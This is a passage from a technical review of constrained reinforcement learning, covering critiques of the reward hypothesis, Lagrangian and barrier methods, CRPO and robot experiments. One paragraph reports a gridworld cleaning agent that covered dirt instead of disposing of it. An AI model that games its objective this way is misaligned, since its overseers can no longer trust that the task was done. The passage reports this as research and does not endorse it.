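The studies also don't rule out that some fixed weight could have worked. Tomilin and colleagues used a weight of 1 for PPOCost on all 24 combinations of task and level. They tried several safety settings for five of the other methods but report no such search for PPOCost. A separate weight for each task might have given better results, especially since 1 was too strict for the speed task and too weak for the height task.

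It is also hard to say how common these failures are outside benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues designed their tasks so that high reward usually brings more cost, and Moskovitz and colleagues looked for constraints that make standard learners unstable. Both choices make conflict between reward and constraints more likely than in an arbitrary engineering project. Collections of real incidents are also selective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them newly documented. It can show that unexpected behaviour occurs, but not how often. It may also miss many unmet targets, because a robot that walks well but uses somewhat too much torque may not surprise its developers.

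## Could a better-designed single reward solve the problem?

The benchmark results don't show whether someone could have written a better reward for those robots. If a target applies to each episode separately, a reward that depends on running totals can ensure that the agent's best policy meets the target. If a target limits an average over many episodes, there may be no reward on the same states and actions that singles out the right policy. In both cases a person still has to write the reward, and experts often get this wrong even for small tasks.

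### The reward hypothesis and its critics

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence, including perception, language and social behaviour, serves to maximise reward.

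*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes Silver and colleagues' defence of a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They acknowledge that some researchers treat learning with several objectives as a separate problem. But they expect solutions to specialised problems to generalise poorly, whereas a solution to the general problem would cover every special case. If they are right, engineers with unmet targets could keep their ordinary algorithms and would only need a better reward.

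Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is a special case of a list of rewards, whereas Silver and colleagues treat the list as the special case. A scalar is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles scalars. An agent that sees speed and torque separately can also learn about other trade-offs while it follows the current one, and can adapt quickly if its designers tighten the torque limit, which is hard to do from the sum alone. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation.

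They also point out that weighted sums can't reach some good compromises. Suppose a robot has three gaits, each scored from 0 to 1 for speed and for saving torque. One gait scores 1 for speed and 0 for saving torque, another scores the reverse, and a balanced gait scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced gait always gets 0.4, while the better extreme gets at least 0.5. No weights would lead the robot to choose the balanced gait, even if the designers need at least 0.4 on both measures.

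This argument is weaker if only averages matter. A robot that uses each extreme gait in half of its episodes averages 0.5 on both measures, which beats the balanced gait. But a weighted sum also has trouble with mixtures.

### Two actions and no right weight

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The average cost over many episodes must be at most 0.5. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its average reward and cost are both p. The best policy is therefore to choose each action half the time (p = 0.5).

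Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty weight λ. The average of reward minus λ times cost is

p − λp = (1 − λ)p

| Weight | Best policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | always A | 1 | 1, twice the limit |
| λ above 1 | always B | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | every mixture is equally good | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The cosine example had the same gap between two extremes. In this problem, no reward formula can make the equal mixture the only best policy, because any reward comes down to two numbers, the average reward for A and the average reward for B. If they differ, the agent should always take the action with the higher average, and if they are equal, all mixtures tie.

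Szepesvári (2020) gives the general argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Every ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. In some constrained problems, every policy without randomness is worse than the best mixture, so these problems can't be equivalent to an ordinary one with the same states and actions. Even with the ideal λ in the reward, many wrong policies score as well as the right one. Szepesvári therefore calls it "seriously flawed" to reason that an engineer who knew this λ could put it into the reward and run a standard algorithm.

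He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move a third of the time, every strategy earns her zero on average. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only the equal mixture leaves him nothing to exploit. With a fixed λ, the agent faces an opponent that never switches, so nothing pushes it towards the right mixture. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards fail for a broader class of goals that includes constrained ones, and recasts these goals as a game between the policy and a changing cost.

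A limit on an average can also make the best policy depend on where episodes begin, whereas in an ordinary decision process one policy is best from every starting point. In Szepesvári's two-state example, an agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing or move right. Moving right adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 on both. If no more than half of the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move right, because the episodes that start on the right offset the loss in the second reward. If three-quarters start on the left, it should stay there two-thirds of the time, and if all of them do, it should never move.

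Designers might prefer to forbid randomness, since a self-driving car that makes decisions at random is hard to defend. But Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

### When does a single reward exist?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals a reward can represent. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible futures. Each future is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Their theorem has five conditions:

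- **Completeness:** any two futures can be compared, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if X is at least as good as Y, this stays true when both are mixed with Z in the same proportion, and mixing can't create such a ranking where there was none.
- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
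- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard account of rational choice. They guarantee that each history has a numerical utility and that the ranking follows expected utility. A designer could then reward each step by the change in utility it brings, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action exists if and only if the goal satisfies all five conditions, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

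They show that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity. Both violations appear in the two-action example. The equal mixture, with a reward and cost of 0.5, is better than always choosing A, which breaks the limit. Mixing each of these policies half and half with B reverses the ranking, which violates independence. The equal mixture's reward and cost fall to 0.25, while always choosing A becomes a policy with a reward and cost of 0.5, which meets the limit and earns more reward.

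B ranks between the equal mixture and always-A, because it meets the limit but earns nothing. Continuity then requires some blend of those two policies to be exactly as good as B. No such blend exists, because any blend that contains some always-A has a cost above 0.5 and is worse than B, while the equal mixture by itself is better.

A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that such a goal is irrational, or that it isn't what the designers want. A robot that overheats its motors in every second run might satisfy a limit on the average, but few engineers would accept it. In other cases, such as the total energy use of a fleet, designers do care about the average. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the biological example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. They conclude that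 no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent a goal of this kind.

The conclusion may not hold if the designer enlarges the state. If the agent sees a coin toss before it acts, a reward of 1 for choosing A after heads or B after tails makes the equal mixture the only best policy. But the designer must already know the right mixture to write this reward.

### Why a finite penalty can't enforce a hard limit

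Many engineers want a limit that holds in every run, and the obvious approach is a large penalty for breaking it. Suppose that a risky gait earns a gain G with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, it breaks the limit and incurs a penalty M. A safe gait earns 0. The risky gait has the higher expected return whenever

(1 − ε)G > εM

which is the same as ε < G/(G + M). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, the agent should take the risk if the gait fails less than once in 1,001 runs. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the threshold to about one in a million. No finite penalty lowers it to zero.

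In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty rules out every violation, as long as some policy can avoid them all. Only finitely many non-random policies sometimes break the limit, so one of them has the lowest chance of breaking it, and the penalty only has to be large enough that the expected penalty at that chance outweighs the gain. But the designer would have to know roughly what that chance is. A very large penalty may also make learning harder by masking the small differences in reward between compliant gaits.

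In practice, penalties may be far too small for this theoretical limit to matter. Knox and colleagues (2023) examined published rewards for autonomous driving. Even under the most risk-averse of these rewards, a driving policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would be acceptable (quoted in Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*).

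Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, help explain why a hard limit is difficult to express. With an ordinary reward, a tiny change in the policy can only cause a tiny change in its expected return. A hard limit requires a jump, because breaking it even once in a billion runs makes an otherwise acceptable policy unacceptable. Reward machines, which give the reward a finite memory of past events, have the same restriction. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

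### What if the reward can depend on running totals?

The best reply to these arguments is to record more in the state. Suppose the agent now chooses between A and B ten times per episode, and the total cost of each episode may be at most 5. If the state includes the number of times the agent has chosen A, the reward can be 1 for each of the first five A's and −1 for each later one. The best policy is then to choose A exactly five times, which earns 5 points at a cost of 5 and needs no randomness. The penalty doesn't need fine tuning either, because each A is worth 1 point and deducting any amount above 1 for every A beyond the fifth gives the same result.

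Ávila Pires and colleagues develop this into a general method. They add a "stock" to the state, which is a starting value plus the sum of the rewards so far (rescaled at each step if there is discounting). The designer chooses a function f that scores the final stock. Without discounting, the reward at each step is

f(new stock) − f(old stock)

Over an episode, these differences add up to f(final stock) − f(starting stock), so the agent gets feedback along the way that agrees with the final score. In one of their examples, an agent must collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3, each apple adds 1, and f(x) = −|x|. The first three apples each earn 1 point, and a fourth loses 1. With a starting stock of −2, the same trained agent should collect two apples.

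For a target that sets a minimum, f can count only the shortfall. The agent then gains nothing from a surplus, which removes the incentive that led the invented walker to trade torque for ever more speed. If there are several targets, each target needs its own running total and a weight on its shortfall. If some policy always meets every target, any positive weights will lead to such a policy, because only such policies have no shortfall. But if the designers also want as much speed as possible, the weights matter again, and the argument about finite penalties applies again.

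A simpler option is to give a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if every total meets its target and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of meeting all the targets, and there are no weights to choose. The drawback is sparse feedback. A robot that takes 1,000 steps receives one number, which doesn't indicate which steps mattered or which target it missed. Until it first succeeds by chance, every episode scores 0.

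Step-by-step differences can help, but not for every target. With a cap on total torque, for example, the differences are zero until the robot goes over the cap. By then it may be too late to fix, and the agent has to learn that its earlier steps caused the overrun.

The larger state also makes learning harder. For an agent that stores a separate value for each state, a running total with 100 levels multiplies the number of states by 100, and three such totals multiply it by a million. A neural network needs only a few extra inputs, but it still has to learn how to act at many different totals. Ávila Pires and colleagues found it essential to vary the starting stock at random during training.

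The experiments used grids of 16 squares and the video game Pong, which are much simpler than controlling a walking robot. In one grid, an agent with a target discounted return of 7 averaged 6.95, and with a target of −8 it averaged −7.87. This shows that one agent can hit a range of targets, but the experiments didn't test how well the method handles several competing targets on a jointed body.

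Running totals also can't represent two kinds of goal. One is a target for an average over many episodes, because the totals reset with each episode. The other is a rule that any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable, so that a 1% chance of breaking a limit is as bad as certain failure. Under an expected return, the 1% chance counts for much less. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward can represent this rule, even with a running total. They also show that a planning method that tracks the whole distribution of returns can handle it when episodes have a maximum length and there is no discounting.

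### How experts design rewards in practice

Even when a simple, correct reward exists, experts often write a different one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran the 24-person survey behind the 92% figure for trial-and-error design. They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty.

The world is a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward gives 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

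More than half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to the experts' tendency to rate how good each situation was, when the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. For example, being hungry but not thirsty is a step towards eating, so it may seem to deserve some credit. But an agent can collect that credit again and again. If the credit is at least as high as the reward for not being hungry, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent then keeps earning reward for thirst, which is already under control, while it goes hungry.

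Most of the experts (68%) also fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm or its settings. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for this world by how well agents trained on them avoided hunger. When they changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one. A reward that an engineer has tuned until the robot meets its targets may therefore stop working when the training setup changes.

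Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and 30 experts is a small group, so the percentages may not carry over to robotics. The sparse reward is also harder to learn from than one that credits drinking, so experts have a reason to depart from it. An engineer who measures hunger directly would notice an agent that only drinks, and could correct the reward before using it. But this check requires comparing the metric with its target after training, separately from the reward.

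## What changes when a penalty grows for as long as its target is missed?

An engineer who finds a target unmet after training can raise the weight on that metric and train again. A learning algorithm can check the metric against its target many times during a single run and adjust the weight each time. The designer then only has to specify the target, because the algorithm finds the weight during training.

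### Searching for weights by hand

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly searching for weights by hand becomes impractical. They chose seven candidate weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, for each of the arena task's three requirements (marker, forbidden terrain and energy), and trained an agent with each combination for 3 million steps.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
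|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the main task |
| Marker and terrain | 49 | Two met both requirements and did well |
| Marker, terrain and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching a goal, so any of the seven weights was enough. Forbidden terrain is often in the way, so the agent crossed it when the penalty's weight was too low and neglected the goal when the weight was too high. A finer grid or longer runs might have produced more good agents, but each extra requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

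### How training finds the weight

Lagrangian methods combine the return and the constraints in a single function:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σₖ λₖ · (J_{Cₖ}(π) − dₖ), with every λₖ ≥ 0

The bracket is the amount by which the *k*-th cost exceeds its limit, and λₖ is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. The aim is to find

max_π min_{λ ≥ 0} L(π, λ)

This matches the original constrained problem because a policy's value is the smallest L that any choice of multipliers can give it. If the policy breaks a limit, raising that limit's multiplier lowers L without bound, so the policy's value is minus infinity. If the policy stays within every limit, L is smallest when all the multipliers are zero, where it equals the return. The best policy is therefore the compliant one with the highest return.

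No program can work with infinite multipliers, so training alternates between two steps:

1. **Policy step.** Hold the multipliers still and improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using the reward R − Σₖ λₖCₖ. The limits drop out here because they don't depend on the policy.
2. **Multiplier step.** Measure each cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − limit)).

The learning rate η sets the size of the second step. Raising λ by one unit changes L by −(cost − limit), so the rule moves each multiplier in the direction that lowers L. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from going negative, which would reward cost. The goal of training is a saddle point, where changing only the policy cannot raise L and changing only the multipliers cannot lower it. PPOLag, from the CRAX benchmark, works this way.

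### The walker with a learned weight

The invented walker has the reward v − λ · v²/4, and its torque cost may be at most 1. For a given λ, its best speed is 2/λ, which gives a torque cost of 1/λ². Suppose that η = 0.1 and that the walker always reaches its best speed before the next multiplier step.

At the faulty weight of 0.5, the torque cost is 4, which is 3 above the limit of 1. The new weight is 0.5 + 0.1 · 3 = 0.8. The cost then falls to about 1.56, so the next weight is 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.56, or about 0.86.

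| Updates so far | Weight | Speed | Torque cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 2.34 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 1.04 |

The weight settles at 1, the speed at 2 and the torque cost at its limit. The same rule finds the right weight on softer or firmer ground, even if the designers don't know how torque depends on speed.

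Once the walker meets the target, saving more torque no longer raises its total reward. At a weight of 1, slowing from 2 to 1.9 loses 0.1 points for speed and gains only 0.0975 for torque. The weight stays at 1 because the walker would speed up again without it.

When a target is easy to meet, its penalty weight can fall to zero. If the hardware can't go faster than 1.5, the torque cost never exceeds 0.56, and each update lowers the weight by about 0.04. Starting from 0.5, the weight reaches zero after 12 updates, and from then on the reward depends only on speed.

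In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) recorded such a shift on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a cube to a target position and keep it visible to a camera 95% of the time, with obstacles in between. At first, all the weight was on visibility. The arm met the visibility target after about 200 training steps, and the weight then shifted to roughly 80% on reaching the position and 20% on visibility.

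Some penalties that researchers call Lagrangian do not grow while their target is missed. Osei applies the term to a penalty on hiding dirt in the cleaning gridworld, but its weight stays at 2 throughout training. The penalised agent stopped covering dirt and disposed of two of the four pieces, while the agent without the penalty disposed of none. However, the penalised agent also trained for 60% more episodes and apparently had demonstrations of proper cleaning to learn from. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of the penalty's effect, and because the weight was fixed, it provides no evidence about a growing penalty.

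### A four-legged robot with a minimum speed

Bohez and colleagues also compared fixed and learned weights on a walking task. They simulated the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground and with noisy sensors. The target was a minimum speed, which the agent had to meet using as little motor power as possible.

The first agents' reward was speed minus a fixed weight times power. None of the four weights tested produced a moderate walk. With the largest, the robot stood still, and with the other three it ran at about 1.25 metres per second and reached the end of the course early.

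Next, they capped the speed reward at the target, a limit that the invented walker's reward lacks. With the largest weight, the robot still stood in place at every target. The table compares the best of the other fixed weights, 0.001, with a learned multiplier. Results are averaged over four training runs, and a negative speed error means the robot was too slow.

| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed weight: speed error / power | Learned multiplier: speed error / power |
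|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 / 104 W | +0.01 / 127 W |
| 0.2 | −0.01 / 210 W | +0.03 / 107 W |
| 0.3 | +0.06 / 155 W | +0.04 / 90 W |
| 0.4 | +0.06 / 196 W | +0.05 / 133 W |
| 0.5 | +0.13 / 251 W | +0.05 / 143 W |

The agents with a learned multiplier met the minimum at every target speed and used less power than those with a fixed weight at four of the five. At 0.1 metres per second, the agents with a fixed weight used less power and came equally close to the target, but fell slightly short of it. Neighbouring fixed weights differed by a factor of about three, so a finer search could have narrowed the gap. But the engineer might have to repeat that search for each target speed.

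A learned multiplier can also lead an agent to do no more than its target requires. In another task, a simulated humanoid had to earn an average walking reward of at least 0.9 out of 1 with as little control effort as possible. It earned 0.903 in the second half of its episodes, while an agent trained on the benchmark's original reward earned 0.990 and used about a third more effort. Designers who want a reward of 0.99 would need to set a higher target.

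### Delay, overshoot and violations during training

In the walker example, the torque cost is above its limit in every row of the table, because the penalty grows only in response to violations. This does no harm in simulation, but a real robot might damage its motors before the penalty weight is high enough.

Faster updates can cause a different problem by making the penalty weight overshoot. With η = 1, the walker's penalty weight jumps from 0.5 to 3.5 after one update, and its speed drops to 0.57, less than a third of what the limit permits. The weight then falls below 1 and oscillates around it.

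The two-action problem shows that some swings never die out. Its best policy flips between always choosing A and always choosing B as λ passes 1. Always choosing A breaks the limit and pushes λ up, and always choosing B brings it back down. Averaged over training, the two policies can meet the limit, but an engineer who keeps only the last policy gets one that always chooses A or always chooses B. Moskovitz and colleagues designed ReLOAD to reduce such swings, with the mixed results described earlier. Real policies change gradually between updates, which may soften the jumps but also adds a delay.

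*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings using control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats that steer a quantity towards a set level. The multiplier is essentially a running total of past excesses, an approach control engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, so the penalty is strongest just as it stops being needed. The cost then drops well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and the cost climbs over the limit again.

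Their remedy adds two terms to the running total:

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · running total + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The engineer chooses the three K's. The first term depends on the current excess and disappears when the cost returns to the limit. If the running total contributes 0.8, the excess is 0.5 and K_P is 1, the weight immediately becomes 1.3. The last term is positive when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit, and zero when the cost is falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

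Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the first term removed the oscillations in a hard task with a 12-jointed, four-legged robot and kept its reward high. Speeding up the ordinary multiplier also removed the oscillations, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The last term kept the cost from overshooting the limit.

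But *Saute RL* (2022), from a second group, found that multipliers with the extra terms performed much like ordinary ones, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a simulated car, the average safety cost during training was 19.9 with no constraint, 16.7 with an ordinary multiplier and 13.7 with the extra terms. The paper's own method, which averaged 0.2, adds the remaining safety budget to the state, much like the running totals discussed earlier. This result suggests that better information in the state may help more than a better rule for the multiplier.

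Researchers knew about violations during training well before this. Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the constrained quantities, then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those estimated to stay within the limits. This nearly guarantees compliance at every update, but simpler Lagrangian methods did at least as well in a later Safety Gym comparison, as Stooke and colleagues recount. Bohez and colleagues also point out that methods of this type assume a starting policy that already meets the constraints, which a robot that can't yet walk doesn't have if its constraint is a minimum speed.

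Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2018, subtracts the learned penalty from the reward. They proved that it converges to a compliant policy under certain assumptions, including that the penalty's multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore pass through many non-compliant policies before the penalty takes full effect.

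The right learning rate also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best compliant policy the same but requires a multiplier 10 times as large, which takes longer to build up. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by comparing the sizes of the reward and cost gradients at each update. With this correction, learning was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

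### Several targets at once

A multiplier has no natural upper limit. If a target is impossible, or the agent takes a long time to learn to meet it, the multiplier keeps growing and can ruin the rest of training. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by forbidding their agent to touch the ground, then replacing the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then, the multiplier had grown so large that learning had become unstable and performance had collapsed.

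Their remedy is to make all the weights add up to 1. Each constraint has an underlying number zₖ that rises and falls like an ordinary multiplier, and the actual weight is

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The constant a₀ stands for the main reward, which gets the remaining weight. A constraint can still dominate the others, but it can't make the total grow. With this change, the agent in the ground-touching experiment remained stable.

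However, several unmet targets can leave the main reward with almost no weight. Suppose a₀ is 0 and five constraints each have a z of 3. The main reward's weight is then 1/(1 + 5 · 20.1), or about 1%. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the agent learned to satisfy all of them but never learned to reach the goal. It had found a trivial behaviour that met the constraints, and it could hardly try anything else without breaking one.

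They solved this by making success a target too. The agent had to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and the weight on this constraint grew for as long as the agent fell short. This gave it a reason to try policies that temporarily broke other constraints, and it ended up reaching the goal and meeting all five requirements. Success alone is a sparse signal, so a further version also applied the success multiplier to the main reward, which gives feedback for every bit of progress. The agent then learned much faster.

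That run took 10 million steps, while the grid of 343 runs took more than a billion in total. The comparison slightly favours the multipliers, because each agent in the grid trained for only 3 million steps. The method also worked in a larger video-game world with four behavioural constraints, where training took up to 50 million steps. However, these agents are game characters whose navigation tasks do not involve coordinating the joints of a walking body.

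### Legged robots with eleven constraints

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking robots with three reward terms and 11 constraints. The rewards are for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. The constraints cover joint angles, speeds and torques, body contact with the ground, foot slippage, gait and similar requirements.

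They do not use Lagrange multipliers. Their method adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint, so the agent maximises

J(π) + (1/t) · Σₖ log(dₖ − J_{Cₖ}(π))

The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit. The pull away from the limit is 1 / (t × slack), where slack is the gap between the cost and its limit. At the paper's setting of t = 100, a slack of 0.5 gives a pull of 0.02, and a slack of 0.01 gives a pull of 1. A target that the robot meets comfortably therefore has almost no influence on training.

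The logarithm of a negative number does not exist, so the formula fails when a target is unmet. In that case, Kim and colleagues use a temporary limit slightly above the current cost and lower it as the cost falls. For a limit of 1, their default margin is 0.02, which gives a pull of 0.5 until the target is met.

Unlike a multiplier, this pull does not grow over time. On the invented walker, a constant pull of 0.5 would act like a fixed weight of 0.5, and the torque cost would stay at 4. This example leaves out the rescaling in the real algorithm, but Kim and colleagues found that weak pulls can fail. When they made either t or the margin ten times larger, unwanted body motion settled at about 0.45 metres per second, above its limit of 0.35. When they made t ten times smaller, the robot stayed well within its constraints but earned less reward.

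At the default settings, the method met every constraint on seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. Kim and colleagues changed only one reward coefficient from robot to robot, though they also adapted some limits to each body. They then tested two of the robots outdoors. In about 25 minutes of data from one of them, the violation rates were 0.7% for joint angles, 0.1% for joint speeds and 0.2% for torques, all below the 2.5% limit.

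For comparison, they tuned a reward with 12 terms and no constraints on one robot, then used it on another that was twice as heavy. The second robot followed commands poorly because the sizes of the reward terms had changed with the body. With constraints, the same transfer worked. The original robot tracked speed commands better without constraints, with an error of 0.36 against 0.50. Most of this gap arose because the two versions used different formulas for the tracking reward. With the unconstrained version's formula, the constrained version had an error of 0.37.

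Kim and colleagues also compare how much tuning penalties and constraints needed. A robot trained only for speed and low torque hit its body on things, slipped and ignored the intended gait. Fixing these faults with extra penalty terms took nine rounds of tuning. One increase in the weight on slippage cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, and they had to reverse part of the increase. With constraints, they set one limit per fault and needed three rounds. This is one example from the people who proposed the method, so another engineer might need fewer rounds with penalties or more with constraints.

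### A task made only of constraints

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero and describe the whole task through constraints, each with a learned multiplier. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six extendable legs with wheels and has to stand up from a random pose. It must finish with its body level and its joints within 0.001 radians or metres of a target pose. On the way, it must not fall, touch the floor with its body or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second.

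The weights moved much as the theory predicts. The weight on falling levelled off early, because the robot soon learned to avoid falls. The weight on keeping the body level rose until the middle of training and then declined after the robot met the target. The weights on the final pose, floor contact and leg speed kept rising, which indicates that the robot still had trouble meeting those targets.

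The limits explain part of this pattern. The tilt limit allows a small final tilt, so the robot can do better than required, and then the weight falls. The limit on floor contact is a probability of zero, which the robot can meet but not beat, so that weight can rise or stay the same but can't fall. Even after training with all the constraints, the robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time. Its final tilt was about 0.06 degrees, compared with 4 to 5 degrees without the tilt constraint.

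For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues wrote five conventional rewards by hand, and none of them got the robot to its target pose. They did not search systematically for weights, and they don't claim that no reward could have worked. The learning algorithm also mattered, since a multiplier version of PPO failed at the same task. The successful policy transferred to the real robot without further training, and the robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

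An agent trained this way has no reason to improve once it meets every constraint. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not suit a task such as walking as fast as possible, and suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks.

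## What changes when unmet targets are served first?

A Lagrange multiplier needs time to grow, and the hypothetical walker stayed above its torque limit in the meantime. An algorithm can react faster if it sets its priorities from the current metrics instead of a running total of past violations. It can ignore the reward until every limit holds, or shift weight onto a metric as it nears its limit. It can also rank the objectives, so that a lower-ranked one counts only once the higher-ranked ones are good enough.

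### Ignoring the reward while a limit is broken

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, propose a method called constraint-rectified policy optimization. Before each policy update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's return and costs. It then follows a simple rule:

- If every cost is at most its limit plus a small tolerance η, take one step that raises the return.
- Otherwise, pick any cost above that level and take one step that lowers it.

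Each step can come from an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. There are no multipliers, so there is no multiplier learning rate to tune.

Suppose the invented walker starts at a speed of 4, changes its speed by 0.1 per update and has a tolerance of 0.1. Its torque cost starts at 4, above the limit of 1, so it slows down for 20 updates until it reaches a speed of 2. It then speeds up to 2.1, where the torque cost is 1.1025, just above the permitted 1.1, so it slows down again and keeps alternating between 2 and 2.1. While the torque cost is within tolerance, saving more torque doesn't affect the updates.

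The rule also works on the two-action problem, where the best policy chooses each action half the time. If each update changes the probability of action A only slightly, that probability rises until the average cost passes 0.5 plus the tolerance, then falls again, so the policy stays close to the right mixture.

Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO approaches the best compliant policy. When training ends, the algorithm picks its final policy at random from those that passed the check on costs. After T updates, the final policy's expected shortfall in return and its expected excess cost are both at most proportional to 1/√T, with high probability. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates. Because the proof requires about T rounds of estimation per update, that means about 16 times as many rounds overall.

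The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate adjustable number for each state-action pair, and a tolerance that shrinks as T grows. The result is meaningful only if some policy meets all the limits. A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network, but adds an error that shrinks slowly as the network gets wider. Halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will stay within its limits during training.

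Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two limits to meet. They compared it with a multiplier method whose learning rate they had tuned. Over ten seeds, CRPO met the limits sooner and then stayed close to them. The multiplier method also met the limits in the end, but before that it alternated between enforcing them too strictly and too loosely, and it earned less reward.

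Results for walking robots are less consistent. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite a study in which a four-legged robot trained with CRPO broke its constraints about 960 times per 1,000 episodes. In their own simulation, a robot trained with CRPO never broke a constraint. The rule also sets no order for fixing broken constraints, so a step that lowers torque may increase tilt, and the next step may undo the first.

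### Shifting weight before a limit is broken

CRPO reacts only after a cost has passed its limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong designed ROGER (Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation) to react earlier. It recalculates the weights at every time step from the ratio of each metric to its limit:

Δ = min(1, Σⱼ (metricⱼ / limitⱼ)²)

weight on the main reward = 1 − Δ

The penalties share the remaining weight Δ in proportion to their squared ratios. Below the cap of 1, each penalty's weight is its squared ratio. If roll is at half its limit and pitch is at 0.3 of its limit, their weights are 0.25 and 0.09, a total of 0.34, which leaves 0.66 for speed.

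| Roll ÷ limit | Pitch ÷ limit | Weight on speed | Weight on roll | Weight on pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
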